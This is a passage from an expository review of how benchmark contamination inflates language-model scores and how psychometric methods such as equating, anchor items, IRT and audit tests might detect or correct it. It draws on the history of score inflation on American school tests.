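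Song and colleagues argue that damaged versions of a question should not consistently beat a complete one on a clean benchmark. If they do, the most likely explanation is that the fragments have combined into cues that trigger the model's memory of the question. Five of the 12 models beat their control score with one damaged version, and ten did so with eight damaged versions.

However, the comparison changes the number of versions as well as their quality. With one version on each side, damage had the effect one would expect without any contamination. Across all the models, 150 answers went from right to wrong and 112 from wrong to right. The advantage appeared only when the answering copy had many versions to work from. Together, nine versions preserve nearly everything. If each independently leaves out a given fact 30% of the time, the chance that all nine leave it out is 0.3⁹, or about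 1 in 50,000. The control has only one restatement, with no others to correct its errors.

Testing a model on several wordings of a question can also help it, apart from any effect of memory, because nine wordings give it nine chances to get one it handles well. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often answer a paraphrase correctly after failing the original, which memory of the original cannot explain.

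The detailed results suggest another cause. The largest gain, 26 points, came from Qwen3.5-35B, whose control score was only 16%. It scored 0% with six, seven and eight damaged versions, then 42% with nine. A model that didn't know the answers to 100 multiple-choice questions would almost certainly get some right by chance, so the 0% runs probably failed for a technical reason, such as answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The same fault may have lowered the control score. Each model's nine comparisons also used the same control score, so one score that was low by chance could produce nine apparent anomalies.

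A fairer experiment would give the control nine complete restatements and repeat every test with questions that no model could have seen. If the gains were as large on the new questions, memory would not explain them. Without those controls, the audit shows only that the models are sensitive to how a question is presented, which does not establish contamination.

### From exposure to inflation

The formula for score inflation is c(m − p), where c is the share of items that leaked and m − p is the amount by which the leak raises the score on those items. Most detectors estimate c at best and do not estimate m − p.

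In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much prior exposure raises scores by controlling which facts the models were trained on. Singh used 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each, where the right answer depended on an invented fact that could not be deduced. For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained one add-on to the model on the facts for half the tasks and a second on the facts for the rest, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Each fact appeared 64 times in training, yet accuracy rose by only 3.2 to 10.7 points from the 25% expected from guessing. The gains mostly persisted after rewording. Singh ran the add-ons at less than half strength, so the figures can't serve as a general correction, but they show how much the effect of equal exposure can vary. For one model, the gain was more than twice as large in one programming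 language as in the other.

For tests with no right answers, it is even harder to get from evidence of exposure to an estimate of its effect. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality and values. GPT-5 could fill in an item's missing key word 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39%. But when Han and colleagues asked for an item by its number, the average model's text was no closer to the real item than a general definition of the trait. They had no model known to be uncontaminated for comparison, and their results don't show whether exposure changes the personality that a model appears to have on the questionnaire.

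### Removing the suspect items

The obvious correction is to drop the flagged items and score the rest. Yang and colleagues did this for their own model. Its score fell from 78.6 to 76.9 on GSM8K but rose from 45.0 to 47.3 on MBPP, a programming test. It changed by 1 point or less on six other benchmarks. They conclude that contamination had little effect on their results.

That conclusion assumes that the flagged items were as difficult as the others. Suppose a clean model would get 80% on the 20 flagged items in a test of 100, and 55% on the other 80, for a total of 60%. A leak raises the flagged items to 95% and the total to 63%. Dropping the flagged items gives 55%, which is 5 points too low, a larger error than the 3 points the leak added. If the flagged items are harder than the rest, dropping them can raise the score even though the leak had inflated it, which may be what happened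 on MBPP. Leaked items that the search missed also stay in the test.

People's scores have the same problem, though IRT can adjust for the difficulty of the remaining items if the testing programme measured that difficulty before the leak. The corrected score is still less precise because it uses fewer items. Going from 50 items to 30, for example, raises the standard error by about 29%.

### Suppressing memorised answers

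Other researchers keep all the items and change how the model generates answers. LNE-blocking, for example, uses the model's confidence in its answer to estimate how contaminated each question is, then blocks the most likely wording more strongly when the estimate is higher. Researchers usually judge these methods by whether the average score returns to that of an uncontaminated model.

Hou, Jiao and colleagues looked at individual questions instead in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-2 on GSM8K's practice questions to get a clean model, then trained it further on 660 of the 1,319 test questions to get a contaminated one. They estimated how often each model would solve each question by sampling 50 answers.

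Without correction, the contaminated model's average score was about 32 points too high. LNE-blocking cut this to about 2 points, but it did so by making two kinds of error that nearly cancelled out. Questions on which it suppressed too little added 10.4 points to the average, and questions on which it suppressed too much subtracted 8.4. The average error on a question, regardless of direction, was 18.8 points, about half the 37.9 points without correction.

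Hou and colleagues consider even that figure too generous. There were many questions the clean model rarely solved, so a method that made every answer wrong would have an average error of only 21.9 points and look like an improvement. They therefore grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them and gave each group equal weight. On that measure, LNE-blocking had an error of 29.3 points, compared with 32.6 without correction. Its apparent benefit depends heavily on the weighting, but it doesn't come close to restoring the model on either measure.

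A 2-point gap in the average score can grow when a different share of the test has leaked, because the errors on leaked and unleaked questions may no longer cancel. If a method leaves scores on leaked questions 20 points too high and pushes the others 20 points too low, the average is exactly right when half the test has leaked but 16 points too low when a tenth has.

Hou and colleagues propose a method called RailCap. It first records the model's most likely answer. Whenever a new answer repeats four tokens in a row from the recorded answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the next recorded token to that of the second most likely token. RailCap had the smallest error in all six of their experiments, but its error was still 14 to 23 points. In the three experiments where the models had trained on paraphrased test questions, LNE-blocking did worse than no correction.

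The researchers could measure these errors because they had contaminated the models themselves and kept the clean versions. A commercial model whose pretraining data included the benchmark has no clean version, so nobody can check whether the errors have cancelled out.

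## Parallel forms and equating

When nobody has a version of a model that hasn't seen the benchmark, an evaluator can write a new form of the benchmark and see whether the model's score falls. A fall may mean that familiarity had inflated the old score, or only that the new questions are harder. Test makers routinely compare people who took different forms, so they try to make the forms equally hard and then adjust the scores for any remaining difference in difficulty. This adjustment is called equating.

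### What makes forms parallel

Two forms are strictly parallel if every test taker has the same true score and the same error variance on both. It then makes no difference which form a person takes. *La cuestión de las mediciones paralelas* (Melià, 2000) lists several weaker kinds of equivalence.

| Kind of forms | True scores | Error variances | Someone with a true score of 60 on form 1 might have, on form 2 |
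|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly parallel | Equal | Equal | 60, measured just as precisely |
| Tau-equivalent | Equal | May differ | 60, measured less precisely |
| Essentially tau-equivalent | Differ by the same amount for everyone | May differ | 57, if form 2 is 3 points harder |
| Congeneric | Related by a straight line | May differ | 56, if form 2 = 0.9 × form 1 + 2 |

According to Melià, forms that are less than strictly parallel need some kind of equating. Nobody can prove that forms are strictly parallel, because nobody can observe true scores. Parallel forms must have equal means and variances, but forms can meet that condition without being parallel. For example, one form could favour people who are good at geometry while the other favours people who are good at algebra, and the average scores could still be equal.

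Test makers usually settle for alternate forms. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines these as versions of a test that measure the same constructs in the same ways, follow the same content and statistical specifications, and are given with the same directions under the same conditions.

### Building a form from a blueprint

Test makers often call the specifications a blueprint. The blueprint for a 50-item mathematics test might require 20 algebra items (5 easy, 10 medium and 5 hard), 15 geometry items and 15 statistics items. Writers produce more items than the form needs. The test maker tries them out, measures how hard each one is and how well it separates strong from weak test takers, and assembles forms that fit the blueprint.

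The people in the tryout should resemble the people who will take the test, according to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003). Similarly, the models in a benchmark's tryout should resemble the models it will be used to test. If every model in the tryout fails an item, the evaluator learns little about how hard that item will be for a stronger model.

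Some testing programmes try out new items during real exams. The federal job test that Wing studied had an unscored part with 15 to 25 versions, and the examiners used some of them for this purpose. Wing warned that people who realised this part didn't count might have tried less hard, which would make its items look harder than they were.

### Equating with random groups

*Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of a 40-item test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, when a new group takes a different form. The new group may be more able, the new form may be easier, or both may be true.

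To measure how much two forms differ in difficulty, a test maker can give both at the same sitting and alternate the booklets, so that the first person gets form 1, the next form 2, and so on. With enough people, the two groups will be almost equally able, and any difference between their average scores will reflect the difficulty of the forms.

Suppose form 1 has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 9, and form 2 has a mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 10. Form 2 is 5 points easier on average. Mean equating subtracts 5 points from every form 2 score. Linear equating lets the adjustment vary along the scale, by matching scores that are the same number of standard deviations from their means:

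(x₁ − m₁) / s₁ = (x₂ − m₂) / s₂

Here x is a score, m a mean and s a standard deviation. Solving for x₁ gives

x₁ = m₁ + (s₁ / s₂)(x₂ − m₂) = 72 + 0.9(x₂ − 77)

A score of 87 on form 2 is equivalent to 81 on form 1, and a score of 67 is equivalent to 63. Form 2 is therefore 6 points easier for the stronger student and 4 points easier for the weaker one. A third method, equipercentile equating, treats scores with the same percentile rank as equivalent. It can follow a curved relationship between the two forms' scores but needs more test takers.

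A test maker could also give both forms to everyone, but this doubles the testing time, and practice on the first form helps people on the second. The examiners in Wing's study first noticed the practice effect while collecting data to equate their forms. If they had attributed the higher averages on the second form to easier items, they would have wrongly lowered the scores of everyone who later took that form alone.

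Language models don't learn from taking a test, so they can take both forms in either order. This makes equating easier with models than with people, provided that the models weren't trained on either form and are still available.

### Linking different groups with anchor items

Many testing programmes give only one form on each date, partly for security, so different groups take different forms. They link two forms with anchor items, which both groups answer.

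In another of Kolen's examples, group A averages 72 out of 100 on form 1 and group B averages 77 on form 2. On 20 anchor items, group A averages 13 correct and group B averages 15, so group B seems more able. The test maker estimates how group B would have done on form 1:

group B's estimated mean on form 1 = 72 + γ × (15 − 13)

where γ is the number of points on the whole test that goes with one more correct anchor item. Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, gives the general formulas and several ways of estimating γ.

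The choice of γ can reverse the result. The test has five times as many items as the anchor, so simple proportion gives γ = 5. Group B would then average 82 on form 1. It averaged 77 on form 2, so form 2 looks 5 points harder. The Tucker method estimates γ from the regression of total scores on anchor scores. Kolen supposes that this method puts group B only 4 points ahead, which implies γ = 2. Group B would then average 76 on form 1, so form 2 looks 1 point easier. All such methods depend on strong assumptions, and Kolen warns that none can fully correct for differences between the groups.

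The anchor should be a small version of the whole test. Suppose group A answers 70% of algebra items and 80% of geometry items correctly, while group B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both groups score 75%. If three-quarters of the anchor items are algebra, group A scores 72.5% on the anchor and group B scores 77.5%, so group B wrongly appears more able. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* found that the anchor items in a British medical exam were easier than the other items, but could not determine how much this affected the equating.

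### Anchors in item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which testing programmes also use to find leaked items, puts ability θ and difficulty b on the same scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, assumes that every item separates strong from weak test takers equally sharply, so the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When θ and b are equal, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. A fuller version lets that sharpness, the discrimination a, vary between items and adds a floor c for guessing:

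P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so if a test maker analyses two forms separately, all the difficulties on one may be shifted relative to those on the other. raschmeas.info's *linking and equating* (2014) compares correcting this shift to converting between Celsius and Kelvin. The test maker averages the anchor difficulties on each scale, subtracts the new average from every value on the new scale, and adds the old average. If the anchors average 0.2 on the new scale and 0.5 on the old one, every ability and difficulty on the new scale goes up by 0.3.

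### What happens when an anchor leaks

Because the link is an average, one bad anchor affects every converted score. The thermometer example uses six anchor points, so misreading one by 60 degrees would shift every converted temperature by 10 degrees.

In the example with groups A and B, suppose that the anchor items don't count towards the score and γ is 2. One anchor leaks to group B, and the share who answer it correctly rises from 60% to 100%. The group's anchor average goes up by 0.4, so the test maker overestimates its mean on form 1 by 0.8 points. The group's actual average on form 2 hasn't changed, so form 2 looks 0.8 points harder than it is. Everyone who took form 2 gets 0.8 extra points, including people who never saw the leaked item. If five anchors leaked this way, everyone would get 4 extra points. The error would also carry over to any later form linked to form 2.

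*Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a circular problem in finding a leaked anchor. The test maker needs clean anchors to equate the forms, but has to equate the forms before a change in an item's difficulty can reveal a leak. The paper suggests two solutions. If applicants' ability has been steady for years, the test maker can assume that it still is and compare the forms directly. Otherwise, the test maker can look for local dependence, a correlation between answers to different items that remains after allowing for ability. People who know one leaked item often know others, so their answers to those items tend to be right together.

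Neither approach works well for AI. Models are improving quickly, so nobody can assume that this year's models are similar in ability to last year's. Models may also get the same items right because they learned from the same legitimate sources, which would produce local dependence without a leak.

### The remade ImageNet test

The best-known attempt to make a parallel form of an AI benchmark involved ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had compared image-recognition models on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether tuning models to those photographs had inflated their scores. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the website that ImageNet's makers had used, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

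Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so better models lost fewer points. Overfitting should have made them lose more, because they were newer and came from more rounds of tuning on the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models. They acknowledged that tuning might have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

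The difficulty of the new test depended heavily on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that a photograph showed the labelled object. The researchers built three versions of the test from the same pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled images from all of them.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
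|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The first version was the main one, and matching was supposed to make it as hard as the original. It turned out to be harder, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequency depended partly on chance. ImageNet's makers had already removed unclear images from the old set, but the new candidates included many unclear images. A new image with seven votes out of ten was therefore more likely than an old one with the same vote to be an unclear image that had scored high by chance.

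Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with two-headed ones. About one in 1,000 fair coins will land heads on all of its first ten tosses. After those tosses it looks like a two-headed coin, but it will soon land tails if somebody keeps tossing it.

They also calculated the size of the error in a simplified case. With n judges per image, a share k / (n + k) of the matched set looks like the unfiltered pool. The constant k depends on how the selection frequencies in the pool are distributed. If k is 4, as in one of their illustrations, the share is 29% with ten judges and 9% with 40.

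When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Earlier measurements had put the new images slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, the researchers found that the selection of images explained about 8 points of the average 11.7-point drop, leaving 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained. Overfitting may account for some of the remainder, but so may other differences between the two sets of images. A lower score on a new form does not by itself show overfitting, even when its makers followed the original procedure closely.

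### Calculating an excess drop

An evaluator can measure the difficulty of a new form with reference models that have seen neither form. Suppose these clean models average 70% on the old form and 66% on the new one, while a suspect model scores 80% and 68%. The suspect's excess drop is

(80 − 68) − (70 − 66) = 8 points

All four percentages contain sampling error. With 500 items on each form, the usual formula √(p(1 − p) / n) gives standard errors of 1.8 and 2.1 points for the suspect's two scores. If the reference average is no more precise than one model's score, its standard errors are 2.0 and 2.1 points. For independent errors, the standard error of the excess drop is

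√(1.8² + 2.1² + 2.0² + 2.1²) ≈ 4.0 points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 8 points. The true excess could be from about zero to 16 points, so the evidence of inflation is borderline.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items. It would be 5.6 points with 1,000 items on each form and 4 points with 2,000. Adding reference models also reduces the margin, but even if their average were exact, the errors in the suspect model's two scores would leave a margin of 5.4 points with 500 items.

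Assuming independent errors probably makes the margin too wide. All the models answer the same items, so if the new form has unusually hard ones, both the suspect and the reference models lose points, and the subtraction cancels part of the error. To get a better margin, the evaluator can draw many random samples of the items, keeping all the models' answers to each item together, and measure how much the excess drop varies across the samples.

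### Scores near the ceiling

The calculation assumes that a harder form lowers every model's score by the same number of points. This is a poor assumption for models scoring near 100%, which get most items right so easily that making the items a little harder has almost no effect.

An evaluator can allow for this by converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale that the Rasch model uses. The reference models' fall from 70% to 66% is 0.18 on this scale. Subtracting 0.18 from the log-odds of 80% gives an expected score of about 77% for the suspect model on the new form. Its score of 68% is 9 points lower than expected, slightly more than the original estimate of 8.

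The correction matters more for a stronger model. A model that scored 95% on the old form should get about 94% on the new one. If it gets 91%, it has lost 4 percentage points, the same as the reference models, so simple subtraction shows no excess, but on the log-odds scale its drop is more than three times theirs.

This conversion is approximate, because a real test mixes easy and hard items. Recht and colleagues found that, for models scoring from 21% to 83%, a similar scale based on the bell curve fitted their data better than plain percentages did.

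A form that is too easy can also hide differences between models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites scores of 91.3% for a Claude Opus model and 90.4% for a Qwen Plus model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On SuperGPQA, a harder benchmark, the two models were more than 20 points apart. The paper attributes the narrow gap on GPQA to a ceiling effect. Contamination of the older test could produce the same pattern, and these scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

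### Finding a clean reference

If the reference models have also seen the old form, part of their drop comes from exposure, and the evaluator will mistake that part for a difference in difficulty. Suppose the new form is only 1 point harder, and the other 3 points of the reference models' drop come from exposure. The suspect's excess drop is then 11 points, not 8. This error is likely because many models train on the same public text.

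Models that finished training before the benchmark appeared are a better choice, unless its makers took the items from older public sources. But such models are usually weaker than the model suspected of contamination. Albano lists population invariance as a requirement of equating, which means that the conversion between forms must be the same for every group. Kolen cites studies that found similar conversions for different groups of people, but the same may not be true of models. If the new form involves longer calculations, it may be much harder for old models and no harder for new ones.

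People could take both forms instead, but the items that are hard for models may not be hard for people. Recht and colleagues also remade CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, and in their small trial people did about as well on the original images as on the new ones that were hardest for models.

There may also be too few clean models for a stable link. Testing programmes with few test takers sometimes borrow information from earlier equatings. NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026) summarises a study in which Kim, Livingston and Lewis tried this on two new forms. With samples of 50 or fewer, borrowing improved the equating of a form about as hard as its predecessor. It made equating worse for a much harder form. AI evaluators often want a harder form because the old one has become too easy for models.

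A test maker without anchors or equally able groups can adjust for other information about the test takers, such as school grades. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, studied the case where this information is a score from another test with several forms. In their simulations, equating that test's forms first reduced the bias in the final scores, especially when the two tests' scores were strongly correlated. An evaluator who adjusts for models' scores on other benchmarks risks a similar bias, since contamination may have inflated those scores too.

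Evaluators don't need clean models if the benchmark's makers prepare both forms at the start. The makers can collect twice as many items as they need, divide them at random and keep half hidden. Recht and colleagues described this design as a better test of overfitting than their own, but knew of no hidden half for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Random division makes the forms equally hard apart from chance differences, so the evaluator can interpret the suspect model's drop directly. In the example above, a drop of 12 points with a margin of 5.4 would be clear evidence of inflation.

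### Common scales for language models

AI researchers have begun to use anchor items to put models on a common scale. Wang and colleagues built banks of anchor items for four kinds of behaviour, including following detailed instructions and resisting pressure to change a correct answer. Nine reference models attempted each item 40 times. The researchers kept an item if at least one model passed it on 20% to 80% of attempts, since an item that every model always passes or always fails reveals little about their abilities. They estimated the items' difficulties with the Rasch model and held them fixed.

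When a new model takes the test, its ability is the only unknown. If it passes items of difficulty 1.0 half the time, its ability is 1.0. Adding it does not change the earlier models' results, and it can get harder items than they did and still be compared with them. If the model is too strong or too weak for the item bank, the system generates new items and has the reference models attempt them to place the items on the same scale.

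Keeping the item difficulties fixed makes the scale vulnerable to leaks. A model that has trained on the item bank will pass hard items more often, so its estimated ability will rise. The scale also depends on only nine models, so an item that happens to suit several of them will look easier than it is.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, treated translations of a benchmark much like alternate forms. They gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors to align each language's scale with the English one. This let them identify items that had become harder or easier than the change of language would explain. They traced the instability in difficulty to particular items rather than to whole languages.

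The same method could help find leaks, because a problem that had leaked only in English would look unexpectedly easy in English. But if most of the items had leaked, the anchors would probably have leaked too, and aligning the scales would hide the change.

The results also bear on which IRT model to use. The rank correlation of item difficulties between languages averaged about 0.50 in the Rasch model, while the correlation for discrimination was only about 0.10 in the fuller models. An evaluator who links forms by difficulty alone therefore relies on the more stable property, though at a correlation of 0.50 many items still change rank. All the language models in the study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so anchors that are stable for them may not be stable for the largest models.

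## Checking score gains with fresh questions

Parallel forms share a blueprint, a format and a style of question, so a teacher who prepares students for one form also prepares them for the next. Scores on the two forms can therefore agree even when both are too high. To detect this, researchers use an audit test, a second test of the same construct that schools have had no reason to prepare for. If scores have risen much more on the main test than on the audit test, part of the rise is probably score inflation.

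Inflation is most likely on high-stakes tests, whose results bring rewards or penalties for students, teachers or schools. Many American states and districts raised the stakes of their tests in the 1980s, and scores soon went up. In 1988 Cannell pointed out that almost every state was describing its students as above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Part of the explanation is that test publishers take the average from a norm group, a sample of students who sat the test some years earlier. If students everywhere have improved since then, most of them can beat that average without any inflation. But teachers had also had years to get to know the tests, which could have inflated the scores.

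### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that they had promised not to name. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test (Test C in the paper) until spring 1986, then switched to a similar one (Test B). It reported scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is typical of a child in the seventh month of third grade, so each tenth of a point is one school month.

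In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 students in 36 schools. The table shows the score of the median school.

| Subject | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | Not reported | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the schools switched to Test B, partly because its norm group was more recent and more demanding. The official scores recovered fully within three years. But the schools scored four months lower on Test C than they had in 1986, when teachers were still preparing students for it. After the researchers converted the Test C results to newer norms, the median school scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

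Reading scores on Test B never recovered. In 1990 the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C, but its Test C score had dropped by four months since 1986. Teachers may have inflated reading scores on the old test but never on the new one. A real decline in reading is also possible, but it would probably have happened in the year the test changed, because Test B scores were almost flat afterwards.

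Changes in the schools' intake can't explain the overall decline on Test C, since the typical school's minority enrolment had changed by less than two percentage points. A bigger worry was that children might not try hard on a researcher's test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 students a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the official test. The results were within one school month or two percentile points of the official scores. Neither lack of effort nor knowledge of Test B's particular questions seems to have mattered much, although practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small loss.

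The researchers also wrote a test that matched the content of Test B but used other formats, such as open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with several right answers. These formats are harder, so the researchers equated the new test to Test B in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one with high-stakes testing that didn't use Test B. Even after this adjustment, students scored lower on the new test than on the official one, by 15 percentile points and seven months in mathematics and by 7 percentile points and three months in reading.

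The parallel form of Test B had shown almost no gap. Most of the score inflation in this district came from preparation for that type of test, so a new form of Test B could not reveal it.

The gap between Test B and Test C scores also varied greatly by school. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C, and one scored more than three years lower. The Test B scale is stretched at the top, which exaggerates the largest gaps, but ranking these schools by official score would still have placed some of them higher because their scores were inflated.

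### How teaching inflates scores

In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) sort ways of preparing for a test by whether they are likely to produce real score gains or inflated ones. More teaching time, harder work and better teaching should produce real gains. Cheating produces only inflation, while reallocation and coaching can produce real gains or inflation.

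Reallocation means moving time and effort towards the content that the test covers. Suppose a mathematics curriculum has ten equally important topics, the test regularly covers five of them, and students would get 60% on any topic. Their teacher then spends more time on the five tested topics, and performance rises to 75% on those and falls to 50% on the others. The test score goes up by 15 points, while the average over the whole curriculum goes up by only 2.5, so 12.5 points of the gain are inflation. The students did learn more about the five tested topics, but it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of all ten.

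In this scheme, coaching focuses on incidental features of the test. If every right-angled triangle on a test has sides of 3, 4 and 5 or of 5, 12 and 13, students can memorise those numbers without learning Pythagoras' theorem. Students who do this will fail when another test uses a triangle with different sides.

Both methods require the test to be predictable. Koretz explained in Education Week (2008) that teachers need to know something about this year's content, format, style or scoring, and that they can usually learn it from old test papers. This is a problem for test makers, because the fixed blueprint that makes forms comparable from year to year also makes them predictable.

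Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, argued that aligning tests closely with what schools are supposed to teach isn't enough to avoid score inflation, though many policymakers hoped it would be. A test made up entirely of important material can still leave out other important material, which teachers then neglect.

### Kentucky and Texas

Researchers who can't give their own test to a whole state can use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of students across the country. Schools have little reason to prepare for it because it doesn't report results for individual students or schools. Each student answers only a sample of the questions, so NAEP can cover much more content than an ordinary test.

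In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a high-stakes test called KIRIS, which was meant to measure much the same skills as NAEP. Koretz and Barron reported in 1998 that fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 77th. The state's NAEP reading average fell by 0.03 standard deviations over the same period. Cech (2008), in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB*, reports that Koretz called the state's reading gains "bogus". In mathematics, gains on KIRIS from 1992 to 1996 were about four times those on NAEP.

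Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the initial score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

Texas had a similar gap. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared NAEP with the state's own test, TAAS, which students had to pass to graduate from high school. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by d = 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for minority students. On TAAS, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Texas made more progress in fourth-grade mathematics. NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, but TAAS scores rose even more.

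The gap between white and black students also differed between the two tests. In fourth-grade reading, the gap on NAEP was one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly, while on TAAS it was about half as large and shrinking quickly. Teachers in low-scoring schools, which have more minority students, reported more test preparation, and this could have narrowed the gap on TAAS without narrowing the gap in reading ability. TAAS may also have been too easy for some students, which would have hidden part of the white students' lead. But this ceiling would also have reduced the gains on TAAS, so it cannot explain why they were so large.

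Klein and colleagues had become interested in Texas because of an odd result from 1997, when they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 of the state's schools. School averages on those three tests correlated at 0.71 to 0.88 with each other, but at almost zero with TAAS mathematics. One of the three was also a mathematics test, and its correlation with TAAS mathematics was 0.02 for school averages and 0.46 for individual students. This pattern could arise if some schools had inflated their scores more than others. The schools weren't a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

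The study came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how the study seemed to contradict an earlier report in which Grissmer and others at the same research organisation had praised Texas's NAEP results. But Grissmer's team compared Texas with other states on NAEP, while Klein's compared the state's NAEP gains with its TAAS gains. Texas could do well on NAEP and still have inflated scores on its own test.

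### Whether a gap means inflation

State tests follow each state's own curriculum, while a national panel decides what NAEP covers. Critics of the comparison therefore argue that students may have made real progress on material NAEP doesn't test. Klein and colleagues quote Linn's warning that a divergence between the two does not prove NAEP right and the state test misleading.

A rough calculation can test this argument. Suppose all of Texas's reading gain on TAAS was real and spread evenly over the skills TAAS covers. If those skills made up half of NAEP and students made no progress on the rest, NAEP scores would rise about half as much. TAAS gains were more than twice as large as NAEP gains for every group, so the overlap would have to be less than half, which is hard to believe for two fourth-grade reading tests. In Kentucky, where NAEP scores did not rise at all, there would have to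 be almost no overlap.

Smaller gaps are much more ambiguous. A broader and more recent comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), used reading and mathematics results from 50 states and Washington, DC, between 2009 and 2024. It excluded the pandemic years and any period in which a state had changed its test, leaving 628 pairs of two-year trends. State scores rose an average of about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. The Kentucky reading gap was extreme, about fifteen times as large, perhaps because KIRIS was new and teachers were still learning it.

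The gap of 0.05 could come from inflation, differences in content or both, and Reardon and colleagues don't choose between these explanations. The two trends correlated at only 0.47 after correction for sampling error. The correlation was 0.61 for the years since 2015, and could be as high as 0.87 if errors in linking one year's state test to the next are large. Some of the disagreement between the tests is therefore noise. NAEP's own typical error in measuring a two-year change in one state is about 0.04, almost as large as the average gap. NAEP can detect inflation as large as Kentucky's, but it can't show whether an ordinary state's scores are slightly inflated.

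*Source of Lake Wobegon* accepts that scores were inflated but blames lax test security rather than high stakes. It also objects that the opposing case relies heavily on a 1991 study of one unidentified district with unidentified tests. Nobody can repeat that study. But if leaked questions or lenient supervision had caused the inflation in that district, scores should have dropped on the parallel form, and they didn't, even though it had new questions and the researchers arranged the testing themselves. Security may well have been the main problem elsewhere.

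Audits are less common than one might expect because they need the consent of the people whose results would be checked. One of the main districts in the 1991 study withdrew weeks before testing, citing the political risk. Koretz said in 2008 that state officials had often refused similar requests.

### Audit items inside the test

A test maker can mix audit items into the ordinary test instead of giving a separate one. Koretz and Béguin called this a self-monitoring assessment in a 2010 paper. The audit items measure the same construct but avoid the features that teachers have learned to expect. They might test a topic that the blueprint usually leaves out, or present a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way.

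Suppose that over three years the success rate rises from 60% to 72% on ordinary items and from 55% to 59% on audit items. The estimated inflation is the 12-point gain minus the 4-point gain, or 8 points. The audit items' greater initial difficulty doesn't matter much, provided that each year's set is as hard as the last. Students answer both kinds of item in the same sitting, so differences in effort are less of a problem than with NAEP. A state can also estimate inflation for every district and for large schools.

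The audit items have to change constantly, because once teachers have seen an unusual item in three successive papers, they will prepare students for it like any other. Audit items also take up testing time, which limits how many a test can include. With only five, a school's result would depend heavily on whether its teachers had covered those five points.

### GSM1k

Benchmark scores matter a lot to AI companies, which use them to advertise their models. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) compare the result to teaching to the test, because an influential benchmark may come to measure how familiar models are with its structure.

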